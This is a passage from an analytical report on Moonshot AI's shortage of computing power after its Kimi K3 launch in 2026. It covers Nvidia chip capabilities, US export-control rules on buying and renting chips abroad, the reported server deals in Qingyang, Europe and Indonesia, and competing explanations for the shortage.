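The cluster completes two and a half times as many tasks. The gain could be larger, because each subagent also has to read its instructions and takes up memory while it works. It could also be smaller if the subagents were useful. If one run in five now failed and the user had to start again, the cluster would complete 50 tasks a minute, still twice as many as before. Members can also run more tasks on the same quota, but if they use all of the saving for extra work, the load on the chips stays the same.

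Moonshot blamed its own settings in its apology, so the limits need not mean that it had too few chips for sensible use of K3.1 Pro. Reuters' *Moonshot resets subscriber quotas after Kimi K3.1 Pro launch issues* (2026) mentioned the K3 shortage and the wider lack of computing power in China, but did not report that either had caused the new limits. The settings and a chip shortage could both have contributed, since wasteful agents can fill a cluster that would otherwise have been large enough, and a company with plenty of spare chips could have handled the extra load while it fixed the settings. Neither 凤凰网 nor Reuters reported another halt to new memberships.

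By late November, Artificial Analysis had marked K3 as deprecated and recommended K3.1 Pro instead. Developers could buy K3 from about 20 companies, many of them faster than Moonshot and some much cheaper. Members who wanted K3.1 Pro in Kimi's apps still depended on how much capacity Moonshot could find.

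## Moonshot's access to Nvidia chips, July to December 2026

Moonshot has never published a list of the chips it owns or rents. Its documents mention a few modest Nvidia chips that it used for testing. Claims that it also used Nvidia's best chips, from the Blackwell generation, come from a White House official, unnamed sources and a set of financing documents whose accuracy Moonshot disputes. None of this evidence shows which chips served Kimi's users in July.

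### Three chips compared

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, keeping its performance below the export limits of the time. The H200 is a much stronger chip from the same Hopper generation, and the B300 is a Blackwell chip. These are Nvidia's published figures, rounded, with the original version of the H20:

| Chip | Memory | Memory speed | 8-bit operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 296 trillion | 2,368 |
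| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s | about 4,500 trillion | at least 36,000 |

US export rules score chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. The H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. The B300's TPP, calculated with 4-bit numbers, is higher.

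Decode depends mostly on memory speed, where two H20s equal one B300. Matching a B300's arithmetic speed takes 15 H20s. Arithmetic speed matters most in training, when the model processes millions of tokens at a time, so the H20 is a reasonable chip for decode and a poor one for training. Prefill, like training, relies heavily on arithmetic.

K3 is hard to serve efficiently on H20s. Its weights take up 1.56 TB, slightly more than the 1.54 TB of memory on 16 H20s, so each copy needs at least three eight-chip servers. Large batches also help less on H20s, because arithmetic starts to take longer than reading the weights once a batch exceeds about 370 users, compared with about 2,800 on B300s. Moonshot could still use H20s for decode and stronger chips for prefill, because its Mooncake platform runs the two on separate machines.

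### What US law allowed in July

Whether Moonshot could lawfully use a chip depended on the model, where it was and whether Moonshot bought or rented it.

On 15 January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider sales of the H200 and weaker chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. The H200 is below both limits and the B300 is above both. The rule also requires an independent US laboratory to test samples from each shipment. Shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half of those to US customers, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

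The relaxation applied only to chips going to China. If a Chinese company wanted H200s for its own data centre in another country, the department's default was still to refuse.

Renting chips abroad was much easier. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US export controls therefore did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where the chips could not be sent without a licence.

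| | Chips in China | Chips abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Buying H200s | Licence needed, decided case by case | Licence needed, normally refused |
| Buying B300s | Licence needed, normally refused | Licence needed, normally refused |
| Renting | The chips needed the same licence to enter China | Generally unrestricted |

### Evidence from July

Moonshot AI's best-documented Nvidia chips are H20s. In the notes to its launch post, Moonshot wrote that it had run one benchmark, PostTrain Bench, on H20s instead of the H100s in the official setup. It also used a version of another benchmark, SWE Marathon, with GPU tasks and speed targets recalibrated for the H20. Moonshot therefore had some H20s for evaluating models. In the notes, it did not state how many it had or link them to training or serving K3.

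According to the post, Moonshot also tested a compiler that K3 had written on an Nvidia L20, and had K3 write faster code for Hopper GPUs and for a chip from an unnamed "alternative vendor". The company was evidently preparing its software for at least one supplier other than Nvidia, but a coding test needs only a few chips.

#### Kratsios's statement

On 22 July, three days after Moonshot stopped selling memberships, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy director Michael Kratsios accused the company of using restricted chips. He wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", likely to train its models, Quartz reported. In the same post, he accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model by training on its outputs.

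Acquiring servers has different legal consequences from accessing them in Thailand. If Moonshot bought GB300 servers, somebody almost certainly broke the export rules, because the US bars their sale to Chinese companies. If it rented GB300s from a Thai data centre that had obtained them lawfully, BIS's long-standing advice suggests the rental was legal. Kratsios did not say where the acquired servers were, but Quartz's subheading merges the two claims by placing the acquisition in Thailand.

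Kratsios published no evidence, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. He may have intelligence he cannot publish, but outsiders cannot check it, and his use of the word "likely" suggests that he was less sure of what the chips were for. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. A week later, Tom's Hardware added in its headline that Moonshot had got around Chinese import controls as well as American export controls. If so, Moonshot also risked trouble with the Chinese government.

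#### The investigation

That same week, a BIS spokesperson confirmed to The Information that the bureau was formally investigating whether Chinese companies like Moonshot were getting access to advanced US chips. The statement does not establish that Moonshot had done anything wrong.

The Commerce Department could respond by putting Moonshot on its Entity List, which restricts foreign companies' access to US technology. An administration official called discussions of a listing preliminary. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that the government would consider sanctions and listings. Even without a listing, the threat could make a supplier hesitate to sign a long contract with Moonshot just when the company needed more capacity.

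#### Blackwell chips for K3 and K4

The Information found better support for one part of Kratsios's statement. Three people with knowledge of the matter said Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. Two people said the company was already discussing a significantly larger model, K4, and wanted more Blackwells to prepare for it.

Three sources are stronger evidence than a social media post, although readers can't tell whether they were independent of one another. Their account makes it fairly likely that Moonshot used some Blackwells for training, but doesn't establish how many. Whether this was legal depends on whether Moonshot bought the chips or rented them abroad.

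According to the report, Moonshot was short of GPUs for serving K3 in July while it was looking for other GPUs to train K3's successor.

### Europe and Qingyang

#### Talks in Europe

In early November, CNBC reported that Moonshot was in talks with at least one European data centre about leasing clusters of 8,000 or more GPUs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Moonshot wanted the GPUs mainly for inference but was also interested in capacity for training. Neither report mentions a signed lease.

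The size of the clusters shows how much more capacity Moonshot thought it could use. Eight thousand GPUs are enough for 125 of the 64-accelerator units that Moonshot recommends for K3. At the rate estimated earlier from Nvidia's GB300 tests, they could serve about 36,000 coding agents at once. Distance would have added little delay, because a signal between China and Europe takes a fraction of a second each way, while users of Moonshot's API were waiting about 50 seconds for K3 to begin an answer at maximum effort.

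The plan was probably legal then. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, described it as exploiting a loophole, because US law did not restrict cloud companies from selling computing power to Chinese customers. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs.

#### The servers in Qingyang

On 10 November, Bloomberg reported on documents describing a deal inside China. According to Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, the documents show that Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 Super Micro servers with B300 chips. The servers were in Qingyang, in western China, the site of one of the country's national computing hubs.

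According to the documents, the price was 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), or about $2 million per server. Bloomberg estimated that this was roughly 350% above the going rate in the United States. If that figure is taken literally, Moonshot would have paid four and a half times the American price, enough to rent 144 servers there instead of 32.

The servers' owner, Lingmeixin, is a Beijing company that describes itself on its website as a distributor of DJI drones. It bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. To pay for them, it borrowed 200 million yuan from Beijing Zhongguancun Bank, using the servers and the Moonshot contract as security. The documents do not show how the drinks company got the servers, and Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had a US export licence. Nvidia said the companies involved were not its customers, and Super Micro said it did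 no business with them.

Moonshot disputes the documents' accuracy. It said it had no business relationship with the servers' owner and had not taken part in or approved the financing.

Either account could be true. A borrower can get better terms by pledging a contract with a famous customer, so Lingmeixin had a motive to invent or exaggerate one. But a bank lending 200 million yuan had good reason to check the contract. Moonshot's name disappeared from the records after Bloomberg asked about them, perhaps because somebody corrected an error or wanted to hide the deal. Moonshot could also have rented the servers through another company and still truthfully denied a relationship with their owner, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

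B300s needed a licence to enter China whoever owned them, and the department normally refused to grant one. If the deal was real, renting the chips instead of buying them would therefore not have made them legal.

At the usual eight GPUs per server, 32 servers have 256 GPUs, enough for four units of 64. They would be weaker than four true supernodes, because the fastest links in ordinary servers of this kind connect only the eight GPUs inside each one. The earlier estimates for K3 suggest what 256 B300s could do:

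- **Chat:** about 112,000 subscribers with short answers, or 34,000 with the long reasoning K3 used at launch.
- **Coding:** roughly 500 to 1,200 agents at once, depending on the length of their sessions.

In the earlier example, Kimi's members ran 3,950 agents at once. The Qingyang servers could have handled between an eighth and just under a third of them. That would have helped in August, but it would have been far too little to end the shortage. The 8,000 GPUs that Moonshot reportedly discussed in Europe would have been 31 times as many as the Qingyang servers had.

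### The November rule and the Indonesian deal

The Commerce Department announced its new rule in mid-November, and it took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions by using the chips remotely in third countries. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had already reported that the rule was coming.

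According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence from anyone who ships or transfers advanced AI chips knowing that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or several other countries. The same applies if the data centre serves companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries, so a foreign subsidiary of Moonshot would not avoid the rule.

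"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. A data centre reaches that with about 760 H200s, or with about 220 to 330 B300s, depending on whether the count uses their 4-bit or 8-bit score. The 8,000 Blackwell GPUs that Moonshot wanted in Europe would total at least 24 times the limit.

Data centres that were already providing this much to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Any capacity Moonshot was already renting abroad therefore did not have to be cut off immediately.

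Chinese AI companies can still make smaller remote rentals of advanced chips without a licence, so the House of Representatives' Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) overstates the rule when it says the rule blocks their remote access to these chips. Data centres that share workloads over a network count as one, but Morrison Foerster's description suggests that unconnected ones are counted separately. In theory, a Chinese company could rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected data centres.

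This would be more useful for serving users than for training models. Each copy of K3 runs independently on as few as eight B300s, so Moonshot could spread its users over many small sites. In a conventional training run, all the chips have to exchange results constantly, which is much harder between separate data centres. The rule's text emphasises training. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage about stopping companies from using US chips to "train advanced SI models" ("SI", for Super Intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). But the limit is on computing power, so a large cluster that only served Kimi users would exceed it too.

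BIS also used the rule to make claims about whether earlier remote-access deals were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims "significant but contestable". The dispute matters for the allegation about Thailand because the government may not accept that renting there was legal in July.

#### A cancelled deal

Within days, Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to two people cited in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Nobody has published the number of chips. At the price in the Qingyang documents, the money would have rented about 590 GPUs for the same period, which is over the new limit. At the American price implied by Bloomberg's comparison, it would have rented about 2,700.

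The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer was US-owned. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had judged the risk of diversion in these countries to be "higher-than-normal". A data centre in Indonesia could therefore need a licence for new chips even if it had no Chinese customers. The rule probably ended the deal, given the timing, though the account comes from unnamed sources.

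The deal was small compared with what larger Chinese companies were arranging. Reuters reviewed records from Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny in Washington over chips that may have reached China. The records list $3.6 billion in deposits from a unit of Alibaba, 24 times the value of Moonshot's Indonesian deal (Stanciuc, *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*, 2 December 2026). Researchers had also found traces of Blackwell chips in six Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Neither finding shows which chips Moonshot had, but both make it more plausible that a leading Chinese company could get some Blackwells.

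### Training K4 or serving K3

Moonshot had to decide how to divide whatever chips it had between current users and its next model. Training a model takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of training text, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Moonshot has not published the size of K4, but suppose it had 200 billion active parameters, about twice as many as K3, and learned from 30 trillion tokens:

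6 × 200 billion × 30 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

If the chips work at 40% of their 8-bit speed, which is a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster, the training run would take this long:

| Chips | Time to train |
|---|---|
| 256 B300s | 2.5 years |
| 8,000 H20s | 14 months |
| 8,000 H200s | 66 days |
| 8,000 B300s | 29 days |

The Qingyang servers would be of little use for training such a model from scratch, but they could serve K3 to thousands of people. Eight thousand H20s would also be far better used for decode than for training. A cluster of 8,000 B300s could do either job well, so using it for one would take substantial capacity away from the other.

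Umans got 552 output tokens a second from K3 on a server with eight B300s, which would earn about $30 an hour at Moonshot's API price. A thousand such servers would earn about $21 million in the 29 days needed to train the hypothetical K4, not counting charges for input. In June, Moonshot's revenue was running at about $25 million a month. Moonshot would lose the full $21 million by using the servers for training only if it could have sold all their output, day and night, but in late July it was turning customers away.

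Delaying training was also risky. K3 was among the best models in the world in July, but by late November Artificial Analysis had marked it as deprecated. If Moonshot had used every chip to serve K3, it would have earned more that summer but might have had no competitive model to sell by winter. The launch of K3.1 Pro on 24 October suggests that Moonshot kept developing models during the shortage, though nobody outside the company knows how much capacity this took from K3's users.

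Good scheduling can avoid some of the conflict. Kimi Code is busiest on weekday afternoons, so Moonshot could use part of its serving cluster for smaller experiments at night. Later stages of training also include reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many trial answers and is trained on the results. Generating the answers is decode work, which suits the H20. The main training run is harder to fit around users because it needs thousands of chips working together for weeks.

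The reports fit this division of work reasonably well. Kratsios and The Information both linked Moonshot's Blackwells to training. By November, more than three months after K3's release, Moonshot was reportedly looking for chips in Europe mainly for inference. But the reports don't show a change of strategy, because they come from different sources who may each have known about only part of Moonshot's search for chips.

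After 19 November, Moonshot's clearest legal route to a large training cluster was to buy H200s in China under the January rule. In the example above, training would take a little over twice as long on H200s as on the same number of B300s, a delay a company could tolerate. But the seller would need a US licence at a time when BIS was investigating Chinese companies' access to chips and had named Moonshot's case as an example. The chips would also have to clear China's import controls.

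## Competing explanations of the shortage

Some commentators blamed Moonshot's shortage on US export controls or a worldwide scarcity of chips. Others thought that Moonshot, a small company, had underestimated demand, or that its decisions about K3 and the launch had caused the peak in demand. These explanations overlap, but they have different implications for how long the shortage would last and what would end it.

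### What each explanation predicts

News reports most often attributed the shortage to export controls. Shen wrote that Chinese labs keep running short of computing power because US rules restrict advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute* (2026) linked the pause to constraints on Chinese companies that serve customers worldwide. Kyle Chan told Scientific American that the controls had "constrained compute capacity for the Chinese AI labs", which "talk about it all the time". If controls were the main cause, other Chinese companies should also have been short of chips, and Moonshot should have paid more for them than American companies did.

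The Next Web attributed the shortage to a wider problem, under the heading "Everyone is short of compute". Park (2026) argued in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 Sold Out in 48 Hours. That’s the Compute Story* that every lab serving a leading model at scale would reach the same limit. If so, American companies with popular models should also have been rationing access to them, and chips should have been expensive for every buyer.

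Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, thought that Moonshot lacked chips but that the key reason for the shortage was probably its failure to anticipate K3's popularity, according to ABC News. Moonshot wrote in its notice that requests had far exceeded its forecasts, which supports this explanation. A forecasting mistake should be fairly quick to correct, because the company can order more chips at the usual price once it knows how many it needs.

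Su also called K3 "very demanding" to run, which makes the shortage partly a result of Moonshot's design. thezvi thought the company was "clearly not charging enough". The Next Web added that Moonshot had to serve all the demand itself because it had held back the weights. If these choices caused the peak, the shortage should have eased when Moonshot changed them, even without new chips.

| Explanation | How long the shortage lasts | Price of extra chips | Could a company with money buy more? |
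|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Until the rules or Chinese chips change | Much higher for Chinese companies | Only with difficulty in China, more easily abroad |
| Worldwide scarcity | Until global supply catches up | High for everyone | Yes, by outbidding others |
| Bad forecast | Weeks or months, until new chips arrive | Normal | Yes |
| Launch choices | Until the company changes them | Normal | Yes, but it might not need to |

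### Why the pause fits all four

The pause is consistent with every row of the table. The load on a service depends on several quantities at once:

share of capacity in use = (users × tokens per user × chip time per token) ÷ chip time available

A bad forecast means more users than the company planned for. Launch choices affect all three quantities in the brackets, because a low price attracts users, maximum thinking effort adds tokens, and a very large model needs more chip time per token. Export controls and worldwide scarcity both limit the chip time available. Moonshot's announcement established only that the result was close to 100%.

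Suppose Moonshot's GPU utilization was 96%. Half as many users, half as many tokens per user, or twice as many chips would each have reduced it to 48%. Nobody can tell from the 96% alone which of these quantities was unusual, and Moonshot published none of them.

Like any shortage, this one also depended partly on the seller's choice of price. Moonshot could have avoided the pause by raising prices until enough people decided not to subscribe. But pricing does not explain why Moonshot had the number of chips it did.

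### Anthropic and OpenAI in July

Anthropic rationed its best model in the same week. From 20 July, it included Fable 5 in its Max and Team Premium plans but let subscribers spend only half their usage limits on it. Those limits also fell by 33% because a temporary bonus ended at the same time, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*. Subscribers on the cheaper Pro and Team Standard plans got a one-time credit of $100 and then had to pay API prices for the model.

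The cut for Max subscribers was smaller than those figures suggest, because the 50% cap already existed. Anthropic had let subscribers use half their weekly limit on Fable 5, according to an earlier announcement quoted by Willison (2026), while the bonus raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%. If the normal weekly limit is 100 units, a Claude Code user on a Max plan could use 75 units on Fable 5 before 20 July and 50 afterwards, a third less. A Pro subscriber's Fable 5 allowance fell from 75 units to zero.

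Anthropic acknowledged that demand for Fable had been hard to manage and said it was still investing in capacity. Willison (2026) recalls in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that Anthropic had originally planned to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions because of concerns over compute. Willison thinks competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made that plan untenable, and wonders whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to free up GPUs. Anthropic was short of chips but still gave Max subscribers more than it had intended to.

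This is good evidence that non-Chinese companies can run short too. But there is evidence from the same month against a uniform worldwide shortage. On 12 July, OpenAI temporarily removed the five-hour usage limit from its Plus, Business and Pro plans, after what one of its managers called an "intense" 48 hours. It was also making Sol more efficient, so that each task would use less of a subscriber's allowance. OpenAI and Anthropic buy from many of the same suppliers, so the difference between them must come largely from how much capacity each had secured and how heavily customers used it.

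Anthropic's limits were also milder than Moonshot's. Anthropic restricted one expensive model and kept selling subscriptions, while Moonshot stopped selling them. But as of December, Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* still lists the 50% cap, which now also covers the newer Fable 5.1 and 5.2. The cap may by now be how Anthropic prices its most expensive models, so it is weak evidence that the July shortage continued.

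### Alibaba's discounted model

Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8 Max, a model almost as large as K3, on the weekend of the pause and described it as second only to Fable 5. Park reports that Alibaba offered paid access to the preview at a steep discount. A company with no chips to spare would have had little reason to attract more users with a discount while Moonshot was turning customers away.

If Alibaba had spare capacity, that would favour the view that Moonshot ran short because it was small or planned badly. Export controls apply to both companies, but Alibaba owns a cloud business and designs its own chips.

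The evidence is thin, though. Neither Park nor The Next Web says how large the discount was or how many people used the preview, and a company may sell at a loss for a few weeks to win a competitor's customers. Alibaba Cloud had also stopped selling its basic coding package only three months earlier. A better test would be whether Alibaba kept the model open to everyone at the discounted price once demand grew.

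### How much computing power China has

Researchers usually compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, which means dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the number for Nvidia's H100. The results for China vary mainly because researchers count different things.

| Estimate | What it counts | China's share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's chip owners data, end of 2025 | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips owned by Chinese companies, without smuggled or rented ones | Just over 5% |
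| Epoch AI's chip imports data, October 2026 | Chips that have ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made ones | About 10% |
| ChinaTalk | Chips in China, including smuggled ones, and chips rented abroad | About 14% |

In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated total sales of each chip and divided them among owners using company accounts, capital spending and studies of large data centres. It found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google alone had the equivalent of about five million H100 chips. The later estimate, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records and puts 72% of the computing power in the United States.

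The highest estimate for China comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up four sources of chips:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
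| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The legal purchases are the most certain, because the sellers publish accounts. For smuggled and rented chips, ChinaTalk's analyst ran many thousands of simulations, each drawing the unknowns at random from plausible ranges. One new criminal case, over servers made by Super Micro, raised the median for chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. A colleague made an independent estimate based on what Chinese models would need for training and serving, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident only of the order of magnitude.

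Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate of smuggling: 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines an estimate of how many chips left legitimate supply chains with an estimate of how many were on sale in China's grey market. Publicly alleged cases account for almost 300,000. The range is wide mainly because investigators may have detected anywhere from a tenth to four-fifths of the trade.

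A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second). If that means 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China. It equals only about 800,000 if it means 8-bit operations.

#### What the totals miss

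H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic speed. China bought about 1.5 million H20s legally, and they count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But memory speed is a better guide to decode performance, and an H20 reads its memory slightly faster than an H100. By that measure, the same chips equal about 1.8 million H100s. H100-equivalent totals therefore understate how well equipped China is to serve models, although K3 runs poorly on H20s.

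Moonshot needed very little of this capacity. By the earlier estimate, about 870 GB300s, equivalent to about 2,000 H100s, could have served 3,950 coding agents at once. That is 0.07% of ChinaTalk's total. Serving them with H200s and less suitable software would have taken 16,000 chips, or 0.6% of the total. Moonshot's real needs may have been several times larger, but China as a whole had enough chips to serve K3. It is less clear why Moonshot could not get more of them.

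Larger companies may have already taken the GPUs Moonshot needed. Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, so they can draw on an enormous American supply when demand grows. A Chinese startup renting at home depends on a much smaller supply, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent also need those chips for their own models.

### Chinese chips and the memory shortage

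Huawei is the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, and Epoch AI expects it to produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. These chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, so their combined computing power would equal that of 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's output. Huawei's total is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch's range.

Epoch based this estimate on how many chips Huawei could equip with memory. AI chips normally use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is hard to make, and the US has restricted it since December 2024.

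| Ascend chips in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower memory that is easier to get |
| 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier |
| 240,000 | Chinese-made HBM |
| 80,000 | Newly smuggled HBM |

Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese-made HBM, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Half of the 2026 chips would have been of limited use to Moonshot in July. Huawei's 950PR has slower memory and suits prefill. The 950DT reads memory two and a half times as fast and suits decode, but it was not due until the fourth quarter. Epoch estimates that the 950DT offers about as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300, so it might eventually help Chinese companies serve large models.

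Moonshot also had to compete for Huawei's chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), Huawei based its revenue forecast on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and Chinese factories could barely keep up. Alibaba and Baidu also make AI chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Alibaba had sold about 470,000 and Baidu 200,000, but together these have less computing power than 100,000 H100s.

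Memory is scarce outside China as well. Park reports that SK Hynix, which has about 60% of the HBM market, warned that 2027 would be the worst year in the industry's history, that demand for HBM would exceed supply until at least 2030, and that spot prices of ordinary memory had risen eightfold since 2025. These figures should be treated with caution because Park cites only the outlet's own tracking of the company's remarks. According to Epoch, even Nvidia, which gets an estimated 52% of the world's HBM this year, is reducing the memory in next year's flagship chip because of cost and limited supply.

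Demand has outgrown a fast-growing supply. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Token use on OpenRouter grew seven- to eightfold in the year to April, although OpenRouter is only one intermediary and its traffic may have grown faster than the whole market.

Worldwide scarcity and export controls therefore reinforce each other. Nvidia has to compete for HBM, but Huawei cannot legally buy the best foreign HBM. Epoch estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei. A Chinese company with a sudden success faces the same higher prices or longer waits as an American one, and also has fewer sellers to buy from.

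Chinese policy has also limited supply. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) estimates that the January US rule on H200 sales could let Chinese companies buy just under a million of the chips. That is more computing power than Huawei's whole output for the year. But Beijing took months to let Chinese companies order them, and then only for certain institutions and uses, according to Tom's Hardware. Beijing wants to protect its chipmakers, so some of the shortage that commentators attribute to Washington may come from China's own import restrictions.

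### Duration, price and access

What Moonshot did after July helps to separate the explanations better than the pause does.

The shortage lasted too long for a bad forecast to explain it fully. Moonshot still had a waiting list at the end of July, limited members again in October and was reportedly looking for at least 8,000 GPUs in Europe in November. If it had simply ordered too few chips for the launch, it should have been able to catch up by then, though demand may have kept growing and Moonshot was developing a new model. Chinese companies had been rationing since January, which also suggests a lasting problem, but either export controls or worldwide scarcity could cause a long shortage.

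Worldwide scarcity should raise server prices in China and the United States alike, while export controls should make them higher in China than in the United States. The documents about the Qingyang servers give a price about four and a half times the American one. If they are accurate, they are the best single piece of evidence for the effect of export controls. But Moonshot disputes them, and one deal through an unusual chain of companies may not be typical of the market.

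Such a price would also have made K3 hard to sell profitably. At four and a half times the American cost, an eight-B300 server would need to produce about 1,500 output tokens a second to break even, instead of 335, but Umans got 552. Payments for input would narrow the gap, especially for coding agents. Export controls can still raise costs enough to make an otherwise adequate price for K3 too low, so thezvi's complaint about pricing does not rule out the controls as a cause.

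Money was not the main obstacle after July. Moonshot raised about $3.5 billion that month. SemiAnalysis estimates that owning and running a B300 costs $2.26 an hour, so 8,000 of them would cost about $158 million for a year, less than 5% of what Moonshot raised. Even at 4.5 times that rate, they would cost about $710 million, or a fifth. Renting would cost more than owning because the price includes the owner's profit, but Moonshot could still have afforded far more chips than it is known to have obtained. In May, Anthropic had gotten access to more than 220,000 GPUs through a single deal.

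The same order would have been much riskier before the launch. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was $300 million in June, so 8,000 B300s at American prices would have cost more than half of that, with no guarantee of demand for K3. A company in that position may reasonably order too little. Su's explanation is therefore convincing for July, but less so for November.

The export-control explanation for July also has a weakness, because renting advanced chips abroad was generally legal then. ChinaTalk's estimate suggests that Chinese companies were doing it on a huge scale. Moonshot could probably have rented more capacity abroad before the launch if it had wanted to and found a willing provider. It may have worried about US sanctions, or about Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad, which the ChinaTalk reader thought were a bigger barrier than distance. But by late November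 a new US rule had come into force, and Moonshot had reportedly dropped its Indonesian deal within days.

In November, roughly 20 companies were selling access to K3, so they had found the chips to run a very large model. This counts against worldwide scarcity as the main cause of the shortage, at least by the autumn, though these companies were sharing demand that Moonshot had faced alone.

Moonshot's launch choices probably explain much of the peak. By the earlier estimate, K3's long reasoning alone cut the number of chat users a given set of chips could support by about 70%. Few companies could have bought enough chips within a week to make up for that. But Moonshot was still looking for capacity in November, after it had introduced shorter reasoning and released the weights, so those choices can't account for the whole shortage.

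Most plausibly, Moonshot launched a model that needs a lot of computing power with too few spare chips, and export controls then made it slow and expensive to get more. Only Moonshot has the information needed to judge how much each factor contributed, especially how many chips it tried to get before 16 July and on what terms sellers refused.

### The dispute over export controls

Supporters of the controls can point to the pause as a sign that the controls work. A company that has to turn customers away loses revenue it could have spent on its next model. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch. Before K3, McGuire argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the controls should stay because Huawei could not catch up with Nvidia. Epoch's estimates support the claim about Huawei.

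Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 are the best reply to the argument that the pause shows the effect of export controls, because they show that a company can ration a popular model without any such controls. The revenue gap also has other causes, including lower prices. The controls still had a large loophole in July. Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, said that Chinese companies could easily rent GPUs outside China, and The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* concluded that this made part of the restrictions pointless. The price in the Qingyang documents and the cancelled deal in Indonesia are better evidence for supporters of the controls than the pause is.

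Critics of the controls draw the opposite conclusion from the quality of K3. A week before the launch, SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", but Moonshot, a company of about 300 people, then released a model close to it. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, argued that the case for controls depends on the assumption that computing power determines what a model can do. Scarcity may even have helped Moonshot. Its president said that scarcity "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency", as Fortune (2026) reported. The company claims that K3 turns computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2.

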